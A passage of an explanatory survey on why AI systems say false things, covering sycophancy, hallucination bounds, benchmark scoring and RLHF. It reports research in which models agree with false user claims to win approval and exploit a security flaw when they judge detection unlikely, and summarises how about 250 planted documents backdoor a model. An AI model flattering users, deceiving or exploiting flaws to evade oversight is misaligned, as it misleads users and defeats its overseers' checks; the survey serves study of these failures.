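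An AI system can go wrong for an extrinsic reason, meaning one that lies in its surroundings. A system that jokes about death when the user is at a funeral, which nobody had mentioned, makes a mistake. So does a medical system that reads only the digital records when doctors have passed on the crucial fact by word of mouth. Sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear, by contrast counts as misalignment because something inside the model detects the user's view and shifts the answer towards it.

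It isn't clear whether an error that comes from a misprint counts as misalignment or as a mistake. Shah and colleagues list incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons, so a model that learned Ekdahl's birth year from a faulty reference book would seem to be misaligned, while one that found the same error on a web page would have made a mistake. Yet they also class it as a mistake when an AI system treated a joke as real advice and suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and the ability to spot a joke is surely inside the system. They could reply that nothing in the system marked the advice as a joke. But nothing in the misinformed model marks 1874 as the wrong year either, so by that reasoning its error is also a mistake.

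The distinction is more useful for choosing remedies. Shah and colleagues would reduce mistakes by making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking their actions before they take effect and deploying them in stages. Making a misaligned system more capable could make it more dangerous, and for such a system they propose the precautions a company might take against an untrustworthy employee, such as monitoring and restricted access.

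The two positions are more similar in practice than they seem, because both depend on whether the system could have given a better answer with the information it had. A model that invents a birthday when it could have said "I don't know" should count as misaligned on either view, but one that sincerely repeats a misprint probably shouldn't.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) takes a different approach, based on the economics of delegation. A principal, such as a shareholder or an employer, hands a task to an agent, who may have other aims or know things that the principal doesn't. LaCroix treats AI systems as agents and says misalignment can arise along three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formal objective captures the real one. The principals axis concerns whose interests count when, for example,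 developers and the public want different things.

His information axis concerns what people can find out about the system, and has little to do with whether the system's own beliefs are true. He takes its three parts from economics. The first is non-verifiability, which means nobody can confirm that the work met its objective. For example, a hospital that never follows up the patients it sends home can't tell whether the assistant ranked them well. The second is hidden action, or "moral hazard", which here means that staff can't see how the assistant reached its ranking. The third is hidden characteristics, or "adverse selection", which are faults the hospital couldn't discover before it bought the assistant, such as poor performance on women's heart attacks.

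LaCroix holds that a system with a perfect objective can still be misaligned because people can't check it. Nyrup (2026), reviewing LaCroix's book in *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, doubts that the comparison with economics is very close. An employee usually knows more about her own work than her employer does, but an AI system may have no information about its own behaviour or be unable to use it. Nyrup suggests keeping the term "value alignment" for the objectives axis. That seems right here, because the hospital's ignorance isn't a fault in the assistant, though it does explain why the hospital may not know which cell of the table its assistant is in.

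A wrong objective can also leave people with false beliefs. Boge's *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* considers systems that scientists use in research. Scientists value truth, knowledge and understanding for their own sake, and they value things such as simplicity and accurate prediction as means to those ends. The epistemic alignment problem is to match a system's objective to whichever of truth, knowledge or understanding the researchers are pursuing.

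Researchers sometimes knowingly accept a mismatch. The training objective of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, mainly rewards putting atoms in the right places and doesn't reward explaining how a protein folds, which biologists also want to understand. Boge isn't very worried about this, since the predictions are valuable in themselves and the trained network may contain clues to the mechanism.

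He is more concerned about mismatches that nobody notices. Particle physicists trained networks called autoencoders to compress and then reconstruct images of ordinary particle jets, hoping that badly reconstructed images would indicate new physics. Early results looked promising. Then Finke and colleagues swapped the two kinds of data, treating the former anomalies as the ordinary images, and the network stopped finding anomalies. The training objective had led it to focus on bright pixels, and the images it had been flagging were simply more complex. The autoencoder had done what its objective rewarded, but the physicists could have formed a false belief about what they had found.

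### A belief that confirms itself

Better information should correct a false belief, if the system can take it in. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that some false beliefs persist despite any amount of feedback, because the system can't represent the truth and its own behaviour keeps producing evidence that seems to support the error. They propose this as an explanation of sycophancy, hallucination and deception.

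The idea comes from *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), an economics paper by Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. As *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) explains, the agents in their model use data to find the best account of how actions lead to outcomes, but choose from a set of accounts "that are all wrong".

Xu and colleagues start with an agent that takes an action *a* and sees a consequence *y*. The agent doesn't know the true probability of that consequence, Q(*y*|*a*), and can consider only a limited class of world models. Each model, labeled θ, gives its own probabilities, Q<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*a*). The class is misspecified if no model in it matches the true probabilities.

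The agent then adopts the model that best fits its experience. The measure of misfit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average value of ln[Q(*y*|*a*) / Q<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*a*)] when consequences follow the true probabilities. It is zero for a perfect match and grows as the model gets worse. The agent minimises this misfit across its actions, weighting each action by its frequency. An action the agent never takes has no weight, so the model can be badly wrong about that action without increasing the weighted misfit.

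Next, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its model. That action produces new data, and the agent refits its model. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under the model that best fits the data produced by always taking that action.

Berk-Nash rationalizability is a looser condition that also covers agents whose behaviour never stabilizes. A set of actions is self-justifying if, for each action in it, some mix of actions from the set would produce data that could lead the agent to choose that action. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to such a set. To find all the rationalizable actions, one starts with every action available to the agent, removes those it would not choose under any belief it could learn from data the remaining actions produce, and repeats until no more can be removed. Esponda and Pouzo proved that, under certain conditions,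 an agent that learns by Bayesian updating takes only rationalizable actions in the long run. Xu and colleagues would therefore call a system safe only if no unsafe action is rationalizable.

### Sycophancy with small numbers

Suppose a user says that the Earth is flat, and a chatbot whose goal is approval can either agree or correct the user. Users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time, so a chatbot that knew both figures would correct the user.

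Xu and colleagues assume that the chatbot can't represent approval rates of 60% and 80% at once, because the two rates add up to 100% in every world model available to it. If agreement succeeds with probability θ, correction succeeds with probability 1 − θ, so the chatbot treats honesty and agreement as a trade-off.

The chatbot keeps whichever habit it already has, because the approval it has seen leads it to conclude that the alternative would do worse. If it has always agreed with users, it has seen 60% approval, so it concludes that correcting them would succeed only 40% of the time and goes on agreeing. If it has always corrected them, it has seen 80% approval, so it concludes that agreeing would succeed only 20% of the time and goes on correcting them.

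When it has done some of each, its best-fitting belief is

θ = (share of agreement × 0.6) + (share of correction × 0.2).

The 0.2 is the success rate that the chatbot infers for agreement from its experience of correcting people. It prefers to agree when θ is above 0.5, which happens when it has agreed more than 75% of the time. So a chatbot that starts out agreeing often enough will end up always agreeing, even though honesty would earn it more approval.

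Other approval rates lead to different outcomes.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | If it always agrees, it expects correcting to get | If it always corrects, it expects agreeing to get | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 40%, so it keeps agreeing | 20%, so it keeps correcting | Either habit can last |
| 30% | 80% | 70%, so it switches | 20%, so it keeps correcting | Honesty |
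| 80% | 30% | 20%, so it keeps agreeing | 70%, so it switches | Sycophancy |
| 20% | 40% | 80%, so it switches | 60%, so it switches | It alternates |

Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding honesty more than sycophancy isn't enough to rule out sycophancy. Correction must receive approval more than half the time, and agreement must receive it less than half the time. They explain hallucination with the same mathematics, replacing agreement with a fluent false answer and correction with a true one.

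The intervention test helps to interpret these cases. When the approval rates are 60% for agreement and 80% for honesty, telling the chatbot both figures would make it honest, if it could take them in, so the fault is a false belief. When the rates are 80% for agreement and 30% for honesty, the same correction would leave it agreeing, because users do prefer agreement, and only a change of incentive would help. In both cases the false belief is about users' reactions, and the chatbot may well know that the Earth is round. Its goal throughout is approval, so it is honest only when it expects honesty to win more approval than agreement.

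In the theory's example of deception, an agent can choose an honest action for a certain 10 points or exploit a security flaw, which earns 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if security catches it. Exploiting has a higher expected score only when the chance of being caught is below 45%, because at 45% the expected score is 100 − (200 × 0.45) = 10, the same as for honesty. An agent that can't believe the chance is above 10% will keep exploiting however often it gets caught, since 10% is as close to the truth as it can get. An agent that can't believe the chance is below 90% will never exploit. An agent that can believe anything from 10% to 60% may stay honest, but it learns nothing about the risk while it does, and an optimistic guess could still lead it to exploit.

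### What the experiments tested

Xu and colleagues tried both games on six models from four developers (they call these six "model families"): Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. In the sycophancy game, a user stated something false, and the model had to choose AGREE or CORRECT. The researchers instructed it to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score", which was randomly 0 or 1 according to approval rates they had set. The model played 50 rounds and saw the results of the latest ten each time. The researchers ran the game ten times for each combination in a grid of 100 combinations of approval rates, and examined the model's choices in the last rounds.

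The results broadly matched the predictions. Models almost always corrected the user when correction usually won approval and agreement usually didn't, and they almost always agreed when the rates were reversed. When both answers usually won approval, the outcome varied widely from run to run. Models switched between correcting and agreeing the most when neither answer usually won approval.

In the deception game, the researchers used the payoffs above, varied the true chance of being caught from 0% to 100%, and gave each model one of three sets of instructions, one for each range of belief. Overconfident agents exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught. Pessimistic agents almost never did, even when there was no risk. Agents with the middle range of belief exploited it less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely once the risk passed 45%.

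### Whether the theory explains trained networks

The theory clearly explains how a system could get stuck in a bad habit while learning sensibly from its experience. The evidence that real models get stuck for this reason is much weaker.

Xu and colleagues assume that the chatbot believes the two approval rates always add up to 100%. According to *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability*, most economic work of this kind also takes the agents' faulty models as given, but economists are usually asking what follows from a known bias. Xu and colleagues need to show that language models have this bias, and they didn't look inside the networks for it. The 50% dividing line also depends on this assumption. If the chatbot believed that the rates always added up to 120%, the line would be 60%.

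A simpler learner could also produce much of the same behaviour. A model that sees only its last ten rounds, and has agreed in all of them, has no evidence about correction, whatever world models it can represent. If agreeing works well enough, it may never try anything else. Economists have studied this problem since at least 1993, when Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published the paper on self-confirming equilibrium that *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* cites. Even a simple rule like "repeat what worked and otherwise switch" would switch most when both answers usually fail and repeat the same answer for long runs when both usually succeed. The main alternative Xu and colleagues consider is a model that knows the true approval rates from the start. The results count against that alternative, but few people would expect a chatbot to know those rates.

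An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a researcher shows a model a record of 90 agreements, 54 of which won approval, and 10 corrections, 8 of which did. An ordinary learner would see that corrections won approval 80% of the time and agreements 60%, and would start correcting. A learner that assumes the two rates must add up to 100% would estimate 56% for agreement and 44% for correction, and would keep agreeing.

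The deception results are weaker still, because the prompts specified the models' beliefs. The overconfident agent's prompt put the risk below 10% and added, "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that ignored its failures was following instructions, so its behavior doesn't show that it couldn't represent a higher risk. The pessimistic agent's prompt also included the line "Safety is your highest priority." That changes the goal as well as the belief, so the experiment doesn't show which change made the agent honest.

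In both experiments, the models learned only within the context window, with no change to their weights. Xu and colleagues justify this by citing theoretical work that treats such learning as a form of Bayesian inference. That may be reasonable for habits a model picks up during a conversation. But they present the theory as an account of what training on human feedback does, and testing that would require training models under different approval rates and seeing which habits they kept. So far the theory mostly redescribes trained networks, though precisely enough that someone could test it.

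Xu and colleagues also propose a remedy called "subjective model engineering", in which developers would limit what a system can believe so that it could never think deception was safe. They suggest adding a separate risk-assessing module that can't report a low risk, training on more examples of failure and caution, or removing the parts of a network that represent optimistic beliefs. In their pessimistic agents, the safeguard was itself a false belief, because the agents acted as though the chance of being caught was above 90% even when it was zero. A triage assistant built on the same principle could never dismiss a heart attack as indigestion, but it also couldn't recognise indigestion, so it would have no good way to decide who should go first.

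## How learning to predict text produces false statements

Learning to predict text can lead a model to give false answers in three ways. The text may be wrong, like the reference book that misprinted Ekdahl's birth year. A fact may appear too rarely for the model to learn it, such as a birthday given only in her obituary. Or the text may be out of date, for example if the museum that keeps her pressed plants moved them to another city after the developers collected their data. Correcting the reference book would fix the first error but not the other two.

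### Falsehoods copied from the corpus

Many people write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which is false, so a model that predicts what people write will tend to repeat it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called such answers "imitative falsehoods" and built a benchmark to provoke them. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. That left 437 questions, and they added another 380 without testing them on the model. They counted "No comment" as truthful, because it asserts nothing false, but also recorded whether each answer was informative.

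The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. Only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The researchers thought that larger models had learned the training text better, including its superstitions.

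Some of the gap could come from smaller models giving vaguer answers, since an answer like "You smash a mirror" counts as truthful. But larger models also did worse at choosing between ready-made answers, where they couldn't be vague. Odd wording in the questions might also have caused the larger models' errors, so Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these, so the misconceptions were probably the main problem.

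The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported in January 2025 that the most capable models now often scored highest on the benchmark, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Post-training explains part of this, because developers train models to be truthful and may use similar questions in that training. But scores also seemed to improve with size among base models. Perhaps larger base models are better at identifying what kind of document they are continuing, and so are less likely to repeat a superstition when the text resembles an encyclopedia.

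TruthfulQA is also easy to game. In the original multiple-choice version, several of the false options were often paraphrases of each other, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The 2025 update offers one true and one false answer instead. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier could still tell the true answers from the false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. The classifier used six features, such as length, and relied mostly on negative words, which are more common in true answers because the truth about a superstition is often that nothing happens. The paper also cites a small language model, trained by other researchers for the same task, that reached 83%. TruthfulQA is still widely used, but a high score is now weak evidence that a model is truthful.

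### Planted documents

Some falsehoods are in the corpus because someone planted them there. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to attack models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, pretrained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The number needed stayed almost the same across these sizes, so the larger models were not much harder to attack, even though the planted documents made up a smaller share of their training data.

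Those documents created a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. The model produced gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. Creating a backdoor is probably much easier than changing what a model believes about a subject that thousands of honest documents also discuss. Slocum and colleagues used about 40,000 documents to implant each of their false facts, though they weren't looking for the minimum. A few documents might be enough for a subject as obscure as Ekdahl's birth year, because an attacker would have little honest text to outweigh.

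### Facts that have changed

Suppose the museum moved Ekdahl's plants to another city last year. Hundreds of older documents name the old city, and each was correct when written, so checking them against the facts of their time would find no errors. Even if the developers add newer text, documents that name the old city may outnumber those that name the new one for years.

A model in this position is likely to be confident. Unlike DeepSeek-V3 guessing at Adam Kalai's birthday, it was trained on hundreds of consistent documents, so it will probably name the same wrong city every time. It also has nothing in its weights to check a claim about recent events against. This may be why Slocum and colleagues' probes missed every false event dated after the model's original training data ended.

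Researchers have studied outdated data less as a separate problem. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) lists it among the accepted causes of hallucination, but its proof assumes that the world doesn't change. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) reports that models handle questions of universal knowledge better than questions that depend on context or time. Because that comparison groups local facts with facts that change over time, it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from outdated information. Outdated answers can also affect grading. *HalluLens* (2025) warns that TruthfulQA contains wrong or outdated reference answers, and a grader using an outdated one could mark a correct, current answer wrong.

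### Facts too rare to learn

Models trained on a corpus with no errors or outdated facts would still say false things. Kalai and Vempala proved this for a simplified case, and Kalai and colleagues generalised it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The version below follows the revised paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

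"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A language model gives every statement a probability, which we can use to judge whether the statement is valid. If the model is bad at judging validity in this way, it must also produce invalid statements when it writes.

Take a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. The corpus contains only valid ones. Now set the model a yes-or-no test. Half the test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the corpus came from, and half are errors picked at random. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

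error rate ≥ (2 × misclassification rate) − V/E − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test items it gets wrong. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces the statements it accepts and how often those statements appear in the text it learned from.

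Suppose the corpus doesn't include Ekdahl's birthday, and the model assigns equal probability to each of 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all. It correctly rejects the 364 errors but also rejects the valid date, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. It accepts no dates, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore (2 × 0.5) − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

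The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. Each error that the model accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/E, so the error adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

The other kind is a valid statement that the model rejects. By definition, the model gives each of these a probability of at most 1/E, so together they get at most V/E. But a model that resembles its training text must produce rejected statements as often as that text does, to within δ. Errors must account for the part of this probability that valid statements don't cover.

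Pretraining tends to make δ small. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. If the model produced its accepted statements too often or too rarely, multiplying their probabilities by a suitable factor, and then rescaling all probabilities to add up to one, would reduce the penalty. For a well-trained model, this adjustment would reduce the penalty very little. δ is exactly the size of the penalty's slope as the factor starts to change from one.

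Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, though it differs slightly from calibration in the usual sense. A model that answered correctly whenever it was certain, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never express more confidence than was justified, but it could still have a large δ because it would say "I don't know" far more often than people do in the text it learned from.

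### Birthdays that appear once

Turning this into a prediction requires an estimate of how often the model will be asked about a fact missing from its corpus. Alan Turing devised a method for estimating this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If all the birthday statements in a corpus are put in random order, the last one is about someone new only if that person appears nowhere else in the corpus. So if 20% of the statements are about people who appear exactly once, the last statement had a 20% chance of being about someone new, and the next statement from the same source has about the same chance.

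Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them whose question is answered nowhere else in the training data. *E* is now the number of wrong answers available for each question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with *N* accounts for chance in which examples the corpus includes, and it shrinks as the corpus grows.

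Suppose a corpus contains 100 million birthday statements. Twenty million people appear once each, and 4 million better-known people appear 20 times each. Then *s* is 20%, although 83% of the people appear only once. With 364 wrong dates for each person, 2/E is about 0.5%. The allowance for luck is about 1.5%. If people come up in questions as often as they do in the corpus, the model must therefore get at least 18% minus δ of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound could not be much higher. In this example, a model with a δ of zero could keep its error rate to about 20.1%.

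The number of people who appear once in the corpus, 20 million, indicates how many others it missed. The model may have memorised the birthdays of those 20 million, so its errors needn't be about them.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus doesn't solve the problem. Someone who writes an obituary usually knows the subject's date of birth. A model that imitates obituaries will give a date of birth about as often as their writers do, but without the information they had.

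Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound has much the same form, but doesn't include questions or the option of abstaining. They illustrate it with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because of the reviews. It is useful for a phone to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that generates whole sentences of this kind at random will mostly describe lunches that never happened. If half of all such sentences appear only once in the training data, about half of those a calibrated model generates should be made up.

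### Experiments and exceptions

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship with very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 facts about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the theory because the models also became less calibrated, which lowers the theory's minimum hallucination rate.

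They then made the models deliberately miscalibrated by repeating some of the training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of them cut hallucination by up to 40%. Repeating examples also significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight tests with fine-tuned language models. This conflicts with developers' usual practice of removing duplicates from their data. The film experiment is only a rough test, though, because a model that uses only the previous item can easily attach the wrong director to a film that appears many times in its training data, and that error has nothing to do with rare facts.

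The once-seen argument explains some patterns in larger models well. For instance, they rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the corpus repeats capitals constantly. The argument doesn't explain as well why chatbots have been notorious for inventing books and articles, since most real publications appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other people's references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. Their more general bound covers this case, because a model that stores facts badly will also fail the yes-or-no test.

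Models can also produce errors because they can't represent a rule. Until the 1990s, a common kind of language model predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the word that determines the answer is too far back. If the two cases are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. Similarly, counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is hard because the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

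### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala warn in their introduction against reading these theorems as proof that language models will always make things up. The bound contains δ, and a model can avoid errors by making δ large. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output looks nothing like its training text. Post-training can also move a model away from imitating text, although benchmarks that reward guessing discourage developers from doing this fully. The argument therefore applies mainly to base models, which are often well calibrated.

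Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that gives any probability to statements absent from its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is well calibrated, and that more data alone won't eliminate the problem. This result assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly state sums it has never seen.

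Other arguments that hallucination is inevitable come from the theory of computation. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the correct answer to every question. They prove that no language model can learn all the functions a computer can calculate. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a stronger result from the same paper, that there is some function for which every model on a list gives infinitely many wrong answers.

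The proof uses diagonalisation. It numbers the models and the questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong on the question with its own number and on every later question.

Kalai and colleagues reply that anyone could build a system that doesn't hallucinate, using a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. This doesn't refute the theorem that no system can answer everything correctly, because under Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's definition of hallucination, "I don't know" also disagrees with the correct answer. But few people would call it a hallucination when a system admits that it doesn't know.

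*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that theorems showing hallucination is inevitable need careful interpretation before they are used to draw practical conclusions. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks. The "correct" answers in the proof are also chosen to differ from those given by the models on its list, which is not how real facts such as people's birth dates are determined.

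*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an argument by Banerjee and colleagues that starts from the halting problem. No program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They argue that it is just as hard for a model to detect its own hallucinations, so no model can catch all of them. But a system can avoid giving false answers without identifying all of them, by giving only the answers it can verify and abstaining on the rest, including many that would have been right.

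The database with a calculator avoids false statements, but it is nearly useless because it can't write a letter or explain a joke. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. So hallucination is avoidable in principle, but a useful system needs some way to distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those on which it should abstain.

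### How a model recognises a familiar name

Language models have internal signals of whether they recognise a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified these signals using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many simpler patterns. Some patterns were active when the model recognised a name, such as that of an athlete or a film, and others when it didn't. By strengthening these patterns, the researchers could make a chat model refuse to answer questions about a familiar name or invent details about an unfamiliar one.

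Ferrando and colleagues found the patterns in the base model, before any post-training. It seems that pretraining had already produced a way of recognising names, and post-training then connected it to refusing. They also found early signs that the patterns interfere with the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the point where the model writes its answer.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refused to answer by default, because a group of internal "can't answer" features was active unless a familiar name suppressed it. The name Michael Jordan suppressed these features, and the model correctly said that he played basketball. They stayed active for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up, and the model said it didn't know. When the researchers artificially switched on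 the features for known answers, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

The mechanism can also fail without anyone's interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI scientist, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. They think the model recognised his name, which suppressed the refusal, but couldn't recall any of his papers, so it guessed. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old and fairly small model, and newer ones may do this differently. But a model can recognise a name without having learned a particular fact about the person. If Marta Ekdahl shared her name with a famous skier, a model might be more likely to invent a birthday for the botanist.

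## How post-training rewards confident and pleasing answers

A model may make up a birthday for Marta Ekdahl even if its internal signals show that it doesn't recognise her name. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, depending on how developers score its answers. Both tests and human raters can give higher scores to a confident guess.

### Guessing on a test

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that knows nothing about Ekdahl has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing her birthday, so guessing earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. On a test like this, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know".

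In 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a made-up fact. Giving the tested model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

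They propose giving the model a confidence threshold, *t*, along with each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So answering raises the model's expected score only if its confidence is above the threshold.

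At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, apparently by mistake, since that would put the threshold at two-thirds.) If a model assigns a 60% probability to Ekdahl having been born in 1874, its expected score for giving that answer is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. It should answer under right-or-wrong scoring, where the expected score is 0.6 points.

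The rule can also change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made far more errors. Their scores per 100 questions would be:

| Scoring | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 24 | 22 |
| Threshold of 0.5 (a wrong answer costs 1) | −51 | −4 |
| Threshold of 0.75 (a wrong answer costs 3) | −201 | −56 |

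The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told either model about these penalties. That is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. A tester could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends that developers change the benchmarks they already use, such as the programming test SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test wouldn't do much good if most other tests still rewarded guessing.

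A few tests do penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, which the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Hallucination also affects the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

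The arithmetic shows that guessing raises the expected score on these tests, but not how much of real models' guessing comes from this incentive. Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy.

### How ratings become a reward

A computer can't easily grade tasks such as writing a letter of condolence or giving advice about a quarrel. For these tasks, developers show people two answers and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual version, called the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

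The reward model learns whatever helps it predict raters' choices. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied which features of an answer predicted those choices, using comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and used them to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Their predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also preferred truthful answers when other features were equal.

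Raters may also prefer answers that sound sure. DeVilling argues in *The Polite Liar* (2025) that raters penalise "I don't know" and choose fluent, complete answers, so models learn to sound as if they know things they don't. In one of his examples, a chatbot with no access to a clock told a user it was 3:47 pm in Tokyo, then apologised when the user pointed out that it couldn't know the time. The paper offers an argument and examples, not new measurements. Its claim that truth has no influence on the reward is too strong, since Sharma and colleagues found that raters did favour truthful answers.

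Raters can reward truth only when they recognise it. A rater may mark down an answer that repeats a superstition she knows to be false, but she is unlikely to notice when an answer gives the wrong birth year for a little-known person.

### From a slight bias to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when training pushes a chatbot towards high-scoring answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method just described.) Their formal model requires only that the reward model scores agreement higher than correction, whereas that of Xu and colleagues requires the chatbot to have a false belief about its users.

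Suppose a user says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the user 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score for agreeing is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. With that penalty, the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

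(its starting probability) × *e*<sup>*βr*</sup>,

where *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. In this example, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5<sup>*β*</sup>. If the chatbot agreed with the user 20% of the time to begin with, the results are:

| Strength of training (*β*) | How often the chatbot agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
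| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

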